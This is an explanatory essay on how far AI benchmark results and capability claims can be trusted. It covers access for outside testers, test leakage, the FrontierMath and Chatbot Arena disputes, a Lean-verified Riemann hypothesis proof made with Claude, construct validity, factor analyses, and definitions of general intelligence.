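A comparison between an AI system and people is only as trustworthy as the system's score, which often comes from the company that built the system. Marcus and Davis therefore asked, as their third question, whether there is a demo where readers can try their own examples. Without one, Marcus warned, "you should be worried about how robust the results are."

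Anyone can now question most of the leading models online. But they can test only the models that companies have made available, and companies often announce results from different ones. The o3 model that scored 88% on ARC puzzles, for example, was a pre-release version. In other cases, a company gives a few chosen testers early access, and everyone else must wait for the launch to repeat their work.

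### Five forms of access

Forms of access differ in which claims they allow an outsider to refute. This table runs from the weakest to the strongest.

| Access | What an outsider can refute | What an outsider still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Examples the company selected | A particular answer, if it is wrong or copied | How often the system gives such answers |
| A public interface | A claim that the system can handle a type of question | Whether it is the same model as last month, or the one in the announcement |
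| A fixed version with known settings | A published score on a public test | Whether the model trained on the test |
| A held-out test run by a third party | A claim that the model does well on new questions of that kind | How it does on anything else |
| Open weights | A claim about how the model works inside | Usually, what its training data contained |

Examples are weak evidence when the company chooses them. If a system solves 2% of problems, a company that tries 500 can expect to have about ten solutions to show.

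A public interface lets outsiders choose the questions, but a few correct answers don't establish reliability. A system that gets 14% of questions wrong still has about a 5% chance of answering 20 in a row correctly. The company can also change the model without notice, so a failure reported in March may have disappeared by April for reasons nobody outside can determine. Testing a fixed version avoids that problem for as long as the company keeps it available.

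Open weights let researchers keep their own copy of a model and run experiments like the one that replaced "Texas" with "California" inside Claude. A new held-out test is usually better evidence against memorization, though, because open weights rarely come with the training data. If a company hasn't released a model, a third party's test may be the only check available.

### How held-out tests leak

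A held-out test set works only while developers can't train or tune their systems on it. The ARC Prize Foundation divides its tasks into three sets with different degrees of protection against such training and tuning.

Developers can study the public tasks, so a high score on them may come from practice. ARC Prize therefore calls a score verified only if it comes from hidden tasks and the foundation's own verification process.

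Commercial models such as GPT-6 Astra run on their companies' computers, so ARC Prize has to send its semi-private tasks to those computers to test the models. ARC Prize requires each company to agree not to retain the data, but acknowledges "the possibility of limited leakage over time". Its other main defense is to release a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year, before the old tasks are overexposed.

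The foundation uses the fully private tasks for its competition. Entrants submit their programs, which run without an internet connection, so the entrants never see the tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes this set as "theoretically free from leakage". But this setup excludes most of the leading commercial models, because they are available only on their owners' servers.

Even if the test tasks are kept completely secret, the scores can leak a little information about them. A developer who submits many versions of a program and keeps the one that scores highest is tuning it to the hidden tasks without seeing any of them.

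### The dispute over FrontierMath

A test can be closed to the public but open to a company whose models are evaluated on it. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. The following month, many people learned that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Fortune covered the reaction in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025).

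Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. OpenAI also has the problems and their solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 that Epoch AI had not yet finished in January 2025.

The critics complained that mathematicians had written problems without knowing who was paying for them, and that OpenAI could have used the problems to prepare o3. Epoch AI's contract had limited what it could say, but it admitted that it should have insisted on being open with the contributors. It also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the problems.

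Under that agreement, a company could still train several versions of a model on other material and then choose the one that did best on FrontierMath. OpenAI went further and said it had not used the problems to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. The timing gives this some support, because work on the problems apparently began around September 2024, only about three months before o3 was announced.

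The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, who believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately. But Glazer said Epoch AI "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on the holdout set. He was right to distinguish between believing the score and vouching for it, because outsiders had no way to rule out cheating, even though there was no evidence of it.

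In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released by then, and it scored about 10%. The original figure could still be accurate, because the two tests used different selections of problems and OpenAI may have given its model a better harness or more computing power. But outsiders couldn't use the version that set the record, so they couldn't find out which of these differences explained the lower score.

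Epoch AI has since made public 10 of the 300 problems, and 2 of the 50 in a harder group. According to its description of the benchmark, which Our World in Data reproduces, OpenAI has exclusive access to a subset. Problems described as private are hidden from the public, but a company being tested may have seen them, so a reader has to check that separately.

### The best of many variants

A company can also gain an advantage without seeing any questions beforehand, by taking a test many times and publishing only the best result. This was the main concern in a dispute over Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by public vote. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor chooses the better answer. The site turns these votes into ratings like those used in chess.

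*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined a sample of these contests and found that companies could test several private variants of a model at once without having to release them or reveal which were theirs. The researchers counted 43 variants from Meta, including 16 on a separate leaderboard for images. The true number may be higher, because they did not count those on other specialized leaderboards, such as the one for code.

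To see why this matters, suppose that a company tests ten variants that are all equally good, and that each would win half its contests in the long run. After 1,000 votes each, their measured win rates will differ by chance, with a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) = 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points

The highest of ten such measurements is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the true level. The company can therefore expect its best variant to show a win rate of about 52.4%, although none of the ten is better than 50%. On the chess scale, a win rate of w corresponds to a rating lead of

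400 × log₁₀(w / (1 − w))

which here is about 17 points.

| Equally good variants tested | Best result, in standard deviations above the true level | Its expected win rate | Rating points gained by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 50.9% | 6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 51.8% | 13 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 52.4% | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 53.2% | 22 |

The last row uses the number of variants Meta had on the main leaderboard. With 10,000 votes for each variant, the gain from testing ten would shrink to about 5 points, so the size of the problem depends on how many votes each variant gets before the company chooses.

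Some variants really are better than others, and choosing the better ones is a normal part of developing a product. Only the part of the lead that comes from luck is misleading. A leaderboard could remove most of that part by discarding the early votes and rating the chosen variant on new ones.

The operators of Chatbot Arena replied that any company could submit as many models as it wanted, so a company that tested more was not treating the others unfairly. That is a reasonable answer to the charge of favoritism if every company knew about the option, but the paper notes that private testing was not an officially stated policy. Equal access also would not fix the statistical problem, because luck would still raise the scores of the companies that tested the most variants.

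Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had not submitted private variants before the study. Their count of other companies' variants comes from contest data, so this conflict of interest gives little reason to doubt it. Their explanation for the rapid changes at the top of the leaderboard is less certain. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3 both reached first place on March 4, 2025. The paper's simulations show that private testing could produce such turnover, but so could the arrival of two strong models at about the same time.

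The same arithmetic applies whenever a company reports the best of several results, as OpenAI did with Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. A reader who knows how many results there were can adjust for luck, at least roughly.

### Checking a proof without testing the system

Outsiders can check some kinds of output, such as mathematical proofs, without access to the system. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points at which the zeta function equals zero. Knowing where these points are helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur.

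Alpöge did not publish a readable paper. He released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, explains that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted four questions to ask about such code eight days earlier. By November 21, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) had answered all of them:

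1. **Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis?** The statement was already in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, and experts had carefully vetted it.
2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people reported that it did.
3. **Does the code prove that statement?** A proof could cheat by changing a definition so that the theorem becomes trivial. Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib and found that they were the same.
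4. **Could a bug in Lean have let a mistake through?** Several other checking programs, written in different programming languages, also accepted the proof. Two of them come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check on computers at the University of Waterloo. It found no errors and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein ran the check with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, but it isn't circular, because the checking programs determine whether each step is valid and anyone can rerun his scripts. He also confirmed a much shorter version of the proof, about 76,000 lines long, that appeared on November 25.

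These checks settle the theorem. The proof would be just as valid if nobody knew who or what had written it.

A computer check covers only the formal version of a proof, however. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on another famous result, OpenAI's work on the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow. They found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written proof published with it, so checking the Lean proof gave no reason to trust the written one. Alpöge's result has no written version, so it avoids this problem but is hard to learn from. Rubinstein's draft guide is 265 pages long and still relies on 13 statements that it does not prove outright. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof, and AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports that the institute's rules require mathematicians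 to understand the proof and broadly accept it.

Claims about the proof were less reliable when no computer had checked them. Alpöge said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and news outlets repeated the figure. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later called the figure a joke and that the real length was about 60,000 pages.

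### What the proof shows about Claude

The Lean code doesn't show whether Claude could do such work again. That depends partly on how much Alpöge contributed.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from Alpöge's announcement, which describes a real collaboration. Alpöge was trying to combine two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, and he guided the work to the corresponding situation in the full problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." For example, the argument repeats a certain operation many times, and Claude suggested how many. Alpöge admits that he has little mastery of some of the mathematics in the later stages, so Claude can't merely have been filling in details for him.

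Torres cites Quanta Magazine's contrast between Alpöge's months of work with Claude and the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. The Riemann proof is therefore good evidence of what Claude can do with an expert who has prepared for the problem since his student days. It is weaker evidence of what Claude can do alone, or with someone who can't tell a promising idea from a bad one.

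Outsiders can't repeat the work. *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) reports that Alpöge used an unreleased version of Claude, and the blog post *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis* (Grey Enlightenment, 2026) points out that he hasn't disclosed how much computing power it needed.

The number of failures also matters. *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* (Howlett, August 2026) reported that Claude had not managed to prove the hypothesis but had made significant progress on a related problem. Suppose that Alpöge and Claude worked on 20 problems of this difficulty and solved one. The proof would be just as valid as if they had solved all 20, but a mathematician deciding whether to rely on Claude would want to know how many they had solved. Even one success in one attempt would not rule out a success rate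 as low as 5%.

Many other AI results are weaker evidence because the system may have memorized the answer or the developer may have picked a problem that suited it. Both explanations are much less plausible here. Claude can't have memorized the proof, because nobody had one. It is also hard to argue that Anthropic picked a famous problem that happened to suit AI. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI more often than any other problem.

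AI has had other recent successes in mathematics besides the proof. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) lists OpenAI's results from the previous six months, including results on a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős and the Navier-Stokes problem. These make it more likely that such work can be repeated, although they came from another company's models. To measure how reliably one system can do it, outsiders would need a fixed version of the system, a list of unsolved problems chosen in advance, and a record of every attempt, including the human help and computing power used.

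### Access by law

Companies have mostly decided for themselves who may test their models. Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models whether or not their developers agree. TNW's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

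Under Article 92 of the Act, the Commission can request access to a model through its programming interface or other technical means, including its source code, and can appoint independent experts to evaluate it. This could give outsiders a deeper look at a commercial model than any public demo. But the power is meant for checking whether companies are obeying the Act and for investigating large-scale risks, so an exaggerated claim about reasoning may not trigger an evaluation.

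It is also unclear how far the power extends to unreleased models. TNW reported in October 2026 that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers companies' internal testing. If they are right, the Commission could examine the Claude that customers use, but perhaps not the version that worked on the Riemann hypothesis.

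## From a test score to a named ability

People can disagree about which ability a score measures even when outsiders have confirmed the score. In July 2026, two Chinese companies announced that their AI models had achieved perfect scores on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for people under 20. GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest* reports that only 7 of the 666 human contestants did the same. One of the companies, RedNote, said that nobody had helped its model and that it had submitted the answers to the contest's organizers for grading. Many readers would conclude from the score that the model is good at mathematical reasoning, but that inference takes several steps, each with its own assumptions.

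| Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| The model scored 42 out of 42 | The grading was correct and nobody helped |
| It can solve olympiad problems | This year's problems were typical, and the model wasn't just lucky |
| It is good at mathematical reasoning | Olympiad problems cover most of that ability and require little else |
| It is good at reasoning | Models that reason well in mathematics also do so elsewhere |

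The contest has only six problems, each worth seven points. A model with an independent 61% chance of solving each one would get all six right about 5% of the time. In 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35, the equivalent of one problem short of a perfect score (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*).

### The parts of construct validity

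Psychologists can't observe reasoning ability directly, so they infer it from people's answers. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced construct validity as a standard for these inferences. It has several parts, and a test can be strong on one and weak on another.

Content validity is the degree to which a test's questions cover the ability being tested and require little else. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) lists the olympiad's subjects as algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. That leaves out statistics, for example, and skills such as choosing a good question or finding the mistake in someone else's proof.

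A test has convergent validity if its scores agree with those from other tests of the same ability. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) estimated models' abilities separately from the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME, an American mathematics contest, and found a correlation of 0.80 between them. The two estimates therefore share 64% of their variation (0.80 squared). This check is fairly easy to pass because both editions have the same format. Agreement between AIME scores and scores on a very different test, such as finding errors in proofs, would be stronger evidence.

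Discriminant validity requires a test to correlate less with tests of other abilities than with tests of the same ability. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives the example of two mathematics benchmarks. If their scores correlate no more with each other than with scores on history trivia, there is no evidence that they measure anything specifically mathematical. Epoch AI found only a modest difference when it compared how 17 benchmarks rank models. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

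Researchers can also statistically remove the influence of one ability and see what is left. *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports creativity scores for 83 models in six domains. A single factor, an unobserved quantity inferred from scores that rise and fall together, explained 81.5% of the variation. After the researchers removed the part that a measure of reasoning could explain, one factor still accounted for 76.8% of the remaining variation. The creativity tests therefore measure more than reasoning, but what they share could be something other than creativity, such as a writing style that earns higher scores.

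A test score has criterion validity if it predicts an outcome that matters outside the test. Freiesleben gives the example of choosing a model to fill in tax forms because of its reasoning score, which makes sense only if models with higher scores do better on the forms. For the olympiad, the outcome might be success in mathematical research. Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis shows that one model can contribute to research, but researchers would have to compare many models with different scores to find out whether olympiad scores predict which models can.

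### What benchmark papers report

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how well benchmark developers deal with these issues. The review started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. After a keyword search and a first screening by a language model, 29 experts chose 445 papers that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The experts then answered 21 questions about each paper.

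| What the paper did | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with others like it | 35.2% |
| Included a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results | 16.0% |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) were for terms whose meaning researchers dispute, such as "harmlessness", so only about 41% of all the papers gave a widely accepted definition. The figure for construct validity is based on a loose standard, since it includes papers that only suggested their design was closer to what users want.

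These percentages are approximate. Two experts independently reviewed each of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, that would mean the two experts gave the same answer for about 76% of papers. Errors of this size are unlikely to explain why so few papers used statistical tests. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

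Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to benchmark developers:

1. Define the ability precisely and measure its parts separately.
2. Measure only that ability, for example by checking whether the answer format causes failures.
3. Choose questions that represent the whole range of the task.
4. Explain the limitations of any older dataset that the benchmark reuses.
5. Test for contamination and keep some questions hidden.
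6. Report uncertainty and compare models statistically.
7. Study the errors to see whether they come from a lack of the ability or from something else.
8. Explain why the benchmark is a valid measure of the ability.

The AIME shows why the choice of questions matters. Contestants can't use calculators, so the problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's AIME score would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

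The review also applies the recommendations to GSM8K, the school arithmetic test, and concludes that it is generally a valid measure of performance on school mathematics questions, although contamination has probably raised scores. Calling it a test of logical reasoning is harder to justify, because its developers say some of the difficulty comes from reading comprehension. Bean and colleagues suggest rating how much of each skill every question requires.

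### A network of predictions

Freiesleben thinks researchers should work out what they mean by an ability before they build a test for it. Following Cronbach and Meehl, Freiesleben proposes defining an ability by its place in a nomological network, a set of predicted relations between that ability, the tasks that make it up and other abilities. The proposal has four steps:

1. List the tasks that make up the ability, and predict how it relates to other abilities.
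2. Build a benchmark for each task, and check that it covers the task and agrees with other benchmarks for the same task.
3. Combine the task scores into a score for the ability, and test whether its correlations match the predictions.
4. If they don't match, revise the benchmarks or the network.

For reasoning, the tasks might include continuing number sequences, judging logical arguments and planning. Freiesleben takes the predictions from research on people, such as that reasoning should correlate with working memory but not with emotional intelligence.

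The advantage is that a claim about reasoning can now fail in more ways. If a model has a very high reasoning score and a very low working memory score, either the tests or the theory is flawed, but the result alone can't show which. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because their design is still immature. That is sensible, but researchers could protect a mistaken theory by always blaming the tests. They could prevent this by saying in advance which results would make them change the network.

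A theory of human abilities also may not fit language models. Kearns argues that it can't simply carry over, partly because people don't have an adjustable size that predicts their performance. There is some evidence for this view. In 2024 Ilić and Gignac tried to sort the scores of 591 models into categories from the same theory that Freiesleben uses, and could not find an acceptable fit. Freiesleben accepts that the network for language models may differ, but wants to start with the human one so that "reasoning" keeps roughly its ordinary meaning. The prediction about emotional intelligence looks especially doubtful, since larger and newer models tend to do better at nearly everything. It might be more likely to hold among models of similar size and age.

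The psychologist Denny Borsboom raises a more basic objection, that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size." In his view, a test is valid only if the ability exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. Freiesleben replies that such a cause would produce correlations, so checking for them is at least necessary. If no such cause exists, a good match with the network would still partly justify describing models in terms from human psychology. But users would then have less reason to expect the pattern to hold in a new kind of model.

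### Separating ability from model size

Kearns, who also worked on the review, tries to estimate abilities from existing scores. A benchmark score can reflect a model's abilities, its size and quirks of the test such as confusing wording. The usual factor model in psychology is

B = LF + E

where B is a table of scores, with a row for each test and a column for each model. F contains each model's abilities, L shows how much each test depends on each ability, and E is the part of the scores specific to individual tests, including errors. The equation has no term for size, so an analysis may treat the effect of size as an ability.

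In Kearns's "structured capabilities model", size affects the abilities, and the abilities affect the scores:

B′ = L[w log n] + E

Here n is the list of model sizes, measured by number of parameters, and w shows how strongly each ability depends on size. A model's abilities can still be higher or lower than its size predicts. B′ contains the scores after a change of scale:

B′ = β + (1/α) × log[(B − c) / (1 − B)]

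The guessing rate is c, β adjusts for a test's difficulty, and α adjusts for how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. The new scale stretches differences near the top. On a test with two options, for example, a rise from 90% to 95% counts twice as much as a rise from 75% to 80%.

Kearns applied these equations to 4,395 openly available AI models and 19 groups of questions from a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard, with tasks ranging from counting objects to recognizing sarcasm. With the ordinary statistical model, one factor explained 72% of the variation the tests shared. That factor was related to the size of the AI model, and Kearns interprets it as a stand-in for size. With the new statistical model, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%.

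The apparent dominance of one factor depended largely on the scale used for the scores, not on whether size was included. When Kearns used the new scale without including size, the three largest factors explained 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as with size included. Including size did improve two measures that balance accuracy against simplicity, though the model's overall fit became slightly worse.

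Kearns also tested prediction by leaving out one group of questions at a time. The new model's average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for a rival method that doesn't account separately for quirks of individual tests. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from one of the 19 groups. Predictions from the AI models' size alone had a much larger error, 3.561, so the scores contain information about those models beyond their size.

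The three large factors look meaningful. One is strongest on tasks such as counting objects and reading tables, and another on tasks that require tracking several changes. But Kearns interpreted the factors after seeing the results, and acknowledges that the next step is to specify the abilities in advance and test whether the data fit. A network like Freiesleben's could supply those predictions.

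### Why most scores rise together

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analyzed more than 4,000 models from the same public leaderboard, but used six benchmarks instead of one. They compared six possible structures and preferred one with a general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark. In this structure, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₀g + a₁s − b)))

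where g is the model's general factor, s is its particular strength on that benchmark and b is the question's difficulty. The values a₀ and a₁ show how much the question depends on each factor.

Scores on the general factor rose strongly with model size, while scores on most of the benchmark-specific factors barely changed. When the researchers randomly reassigned questions to benchmarks, some of the more flexible factor structures still fitted well, so the benchmark a question comes from only partly explains which other questions it groups with. When the researchers ranked models by the general factor, about 90% of the top tenth stayed in the top tenth, but only one model in the top 1% stayed in the top 1%.

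Hardy and colleagues call the general factor "real and stable", whereas Kearns calls a similar factor illusory. They agree that it is related to model size, but that doesn't settle whether it is an ability. In a school with pupils aged 6 to 16, vocabulary, arithmetic and shoe size all increase with age, but shoe size is not an ability.

Other analyses also find a large common factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one that explained 75% of the variation across 156 models. The figure is typically 40% to 60% in human intelligence tests, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). Krakauer separates the statistical pattern from the further claim that a single ability causes it.

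An invented example shows how the pattern could arise without such an ability. Suppose that developers work on five unrelated skills and improve all of them every year. If release date explains 70% of the variation in each skill and the rest is independent, any two scores will have a correlation of 0.7. The largest common factor will then explain

(1 + 4 × 0.7) / 5 = 76%

of the variation. An analyst who knew only the scores could easily mistake this for general intelligence.

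Krakauer tested this explanation on 19 models and five benchmarks. The largest factor explained 90% of the variation at first and 77% after Krakauer removed the linear trend over time, so release date was only part of the explanation in this small sample. But models released at the same time also differ in size, training data and how much their developers spent, any of which could affect all the scores together.

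Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, developers have to improve each ability separately, and they do so because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

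Epoch AI found slight evidence for the contingent world in a second, weaker pattern. Several Claude models from 2024 and 2025 were relatively good at carrying out tasks on a computer but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics, which seemed to fit Anthropic's priorities at the time. The pattern was only borderline significant. Claude's later work on the Riemann hypothesis shows that the weakness in mathematics did not last.

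Factor analysis also can't detect an ability that all models share or all lack, because, as the ADeLe Team points out, it looks for differences between models. The olympiad is becoming an example. Deedy Das, an investor, reported that he gave the 2026 problems to four leading models and that all of them scored 42. When every model gets the same score, that score can't correlate with anything, however much reasoning the problems took.

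Stronger evidence for a single underlying ability would come from experiments that change something:

- Train a model on one kind of task and test it on others that seem unrelated. If one ability governs them all, the other scores should improve too.
- Disable a part of the model that many tasks appear to use. Scores on those tasks should fall together, while other skills remain. Anthropic's experiments on Claude's multi-step reasoning found something like this.
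- Give a new and unusual test to models of similar size and age, and see whether their scores match the general factor. This is difficult for outsiders, who rarely know what a model has seen in training and so can't be sure what is unusual for it.

### Prediction without a theory

A test can be useful even if nobody knows what it measures. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number. According to Epoch AI, this lets people compare models released so far apart that no single benchmark can distinguish them all. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) uses three statistical factors to predict scores. The number of factors was chosen from the data, not from a theory of intelligence. A company that wants a model to fill in tax forms may need to know only that higher scores go with fewer mistakes.

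Kearns's results support this view, since a more careful account of abilities did not predict performance significantly better. But a theory may help when the task is new. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) proposes choosing a set of abilities and types of knowledge in advance, then rating how much of each a question demands. The first version uses 18 scales, including ones for reasoning, attention and several kinds of knowledge. Researchers can compare a question's demands with a model's strengths to predict whether the model will answer correctly.

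The ADeLe Team, which developed the scales, tested them on 15 models. Its predictor estimated each model's chance of answering a question correctly. On types of task not used to build it, the predictor gave a higher chance to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong in 73% to 85% of pairs, depending on the model. Guessing would achieve 50%. The team also used the scales to check 14 benchmarks. By the team's criteria, nine of them measured none of their claimed abilities well.

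Prediction without a theory is safest when new models and tasks resemble the old ones. A new training method could change how scores relate to one another, and a formula fitted to past results may not reveal this. In Krakauer's data, the largest factor's share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% after reasoning models arrived. The later figure comes from only four models, so it is weak evidence of a change, but it shows why such formulas need regular checking. Someone who uses olympiad scores only to choose a model for similar problems can check directly whether the scores still predict performance, but saying that the model can reason is also a claim about tasks for which there may be no scores yet.

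## What a result shows about general intelligence

A claim that a system has reached general intelligence covers far more tasks than anyone has tested, and how many more depends on the definition of AGI, which has varied from the start. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recounts that Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997 for systems that rival the human brain and could do the work of a human mind in nearly any operation. In 2001 Shane Legg independently coined it as the title of a book by Ben Goertzel, where it meant systems with some self-understanding and "autonomous self-control" that could learn to solve problems nobody had prepared them for. Later definitions keep different parts of these descriptions, so claims based on them need different evidence.

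### Reward in every computable environment

The most general definition of intelligence is a formula from *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007). The paper reviews psychologists' definitions and concludes that most of them describe "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

To make this exact, they treat any test as an exchange. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins each round and pays the player for guessing the number of heads. A good player guesses one head every time, unless the results suggest that the coins are biased. An agent's universal intelligence is

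Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect there, which is never more than 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum covers every environment of this kind that a computer could simulate.

There are infinitely many such environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter weight simpler ones more heavily in order to reward the use of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. IQ tests reward it too. Someone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 should say 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

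Each extra bit in an environment's program halves that environment's weight. Suppose there are only three environments, with programs of 3, 5 and 13 bits. A specialist earns 0.9 in the simplest one and 0.1 in each of the other two. An all-rounder earns 0.6 in all three.

Specialist: 0.9/8 + 0.1/32 + 0.1/8,192 = 0.116

All-rounder: 0.6/8 + 0.6/32 + 0.6/8,192 = 0.094

The specialist wins because the simplest environment outweighs the other two combined. The full sum includes infinitely many complicated environments, which can count for much more together, but any one of them, such as running a hospital ward, would hardly affect the score. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure K. Legg and Hutter expect this choice to matter little among reasonable languages, but a difference of 10 bits in K would change an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024.

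Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that turning it into a practical test "is not straightforward." *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions but rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify the weights. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines progress in AI as a rise in this score but calls the score hypothetical.

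Researchers would need results from a very broad sample of environments to support a claim under this definition. Even then, the formula only ranks agents and doesn't set a score at which intelligence becomes general.

### Efficiency at learning new skills

Legg and Hutter's formula gives full credit to an agent that already knows how to do well in an environment. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects to measuring skill this way, because developers can produce skill at any task with enough built-in knowledge or practice. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how much new situations differ from that experience.

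Suppose two programs reach the same standard at a new card game, the first after 20 hands and the second after 2 million. They are equally skilled, but if they started with the same knowledge, the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

Comparing an AI system with people is fair only if both start with similar knowledge. Chollet therefore proposes tasks that need only what humans seem to be born with, which he takes to be basic ideas about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and geometry. He adds that AI systems with more extensive built-in knowledge should not take such a test. That rule is hard to apply to language models, which train on an enormous amount of text before the test. That training could count as starting knowledge or as experience, but a measure of efficiency has to account for it.

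ARC Prize similarly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games in ARC-AGI-3 measure part of this efficiency by counting actions, since each action gives the model experience with the game, but they don't measure the experience it gained in training. A claim of AGI under this definition needs results on many kinds of skill, a count of the practice each one took, and an account of anything similar in the training data, which companies rarely provide.

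### DeepMind's levels

*Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, a 2023 Noema essay by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, argued that language models were already general. It compared them to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was far slower than today's machines but could still be programmed for many purposes.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, agreed that generality was crucial but replied that it had to come with good performance. A model that attempts mathematics and often gets it wrong is general in a weak sense. They proposed five levels, each of which a system reaches by meeting a standard on most non-physical tasks:

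- **Emerging:** equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person
- **Competent:** at least as good as the median skilled adult
- **Expert:** at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults
- **Exceptional:** at or above the 99th percentile
- **Superhuman:** better than everyone

Above the lowest level, Morris and colleagues compare an AI system only with people who have the skill being tested. A test of English writing, for example, would leave out adults who are not fluent in English. By these standards, they rated the 2023 version of ChatGPT "Emerging" and thought "Competent" came closest to what most people mean by AGI.

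The scheme makes it easier to refute a claim that a system has reached a level than to confirm one. Evaluators can refute the claim by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't, but to confirm it they need a broad set of tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. Morris and colleagues did not supply such a set or say what share of it a system must pass, though they expected the share to be very high but probably below 100%.

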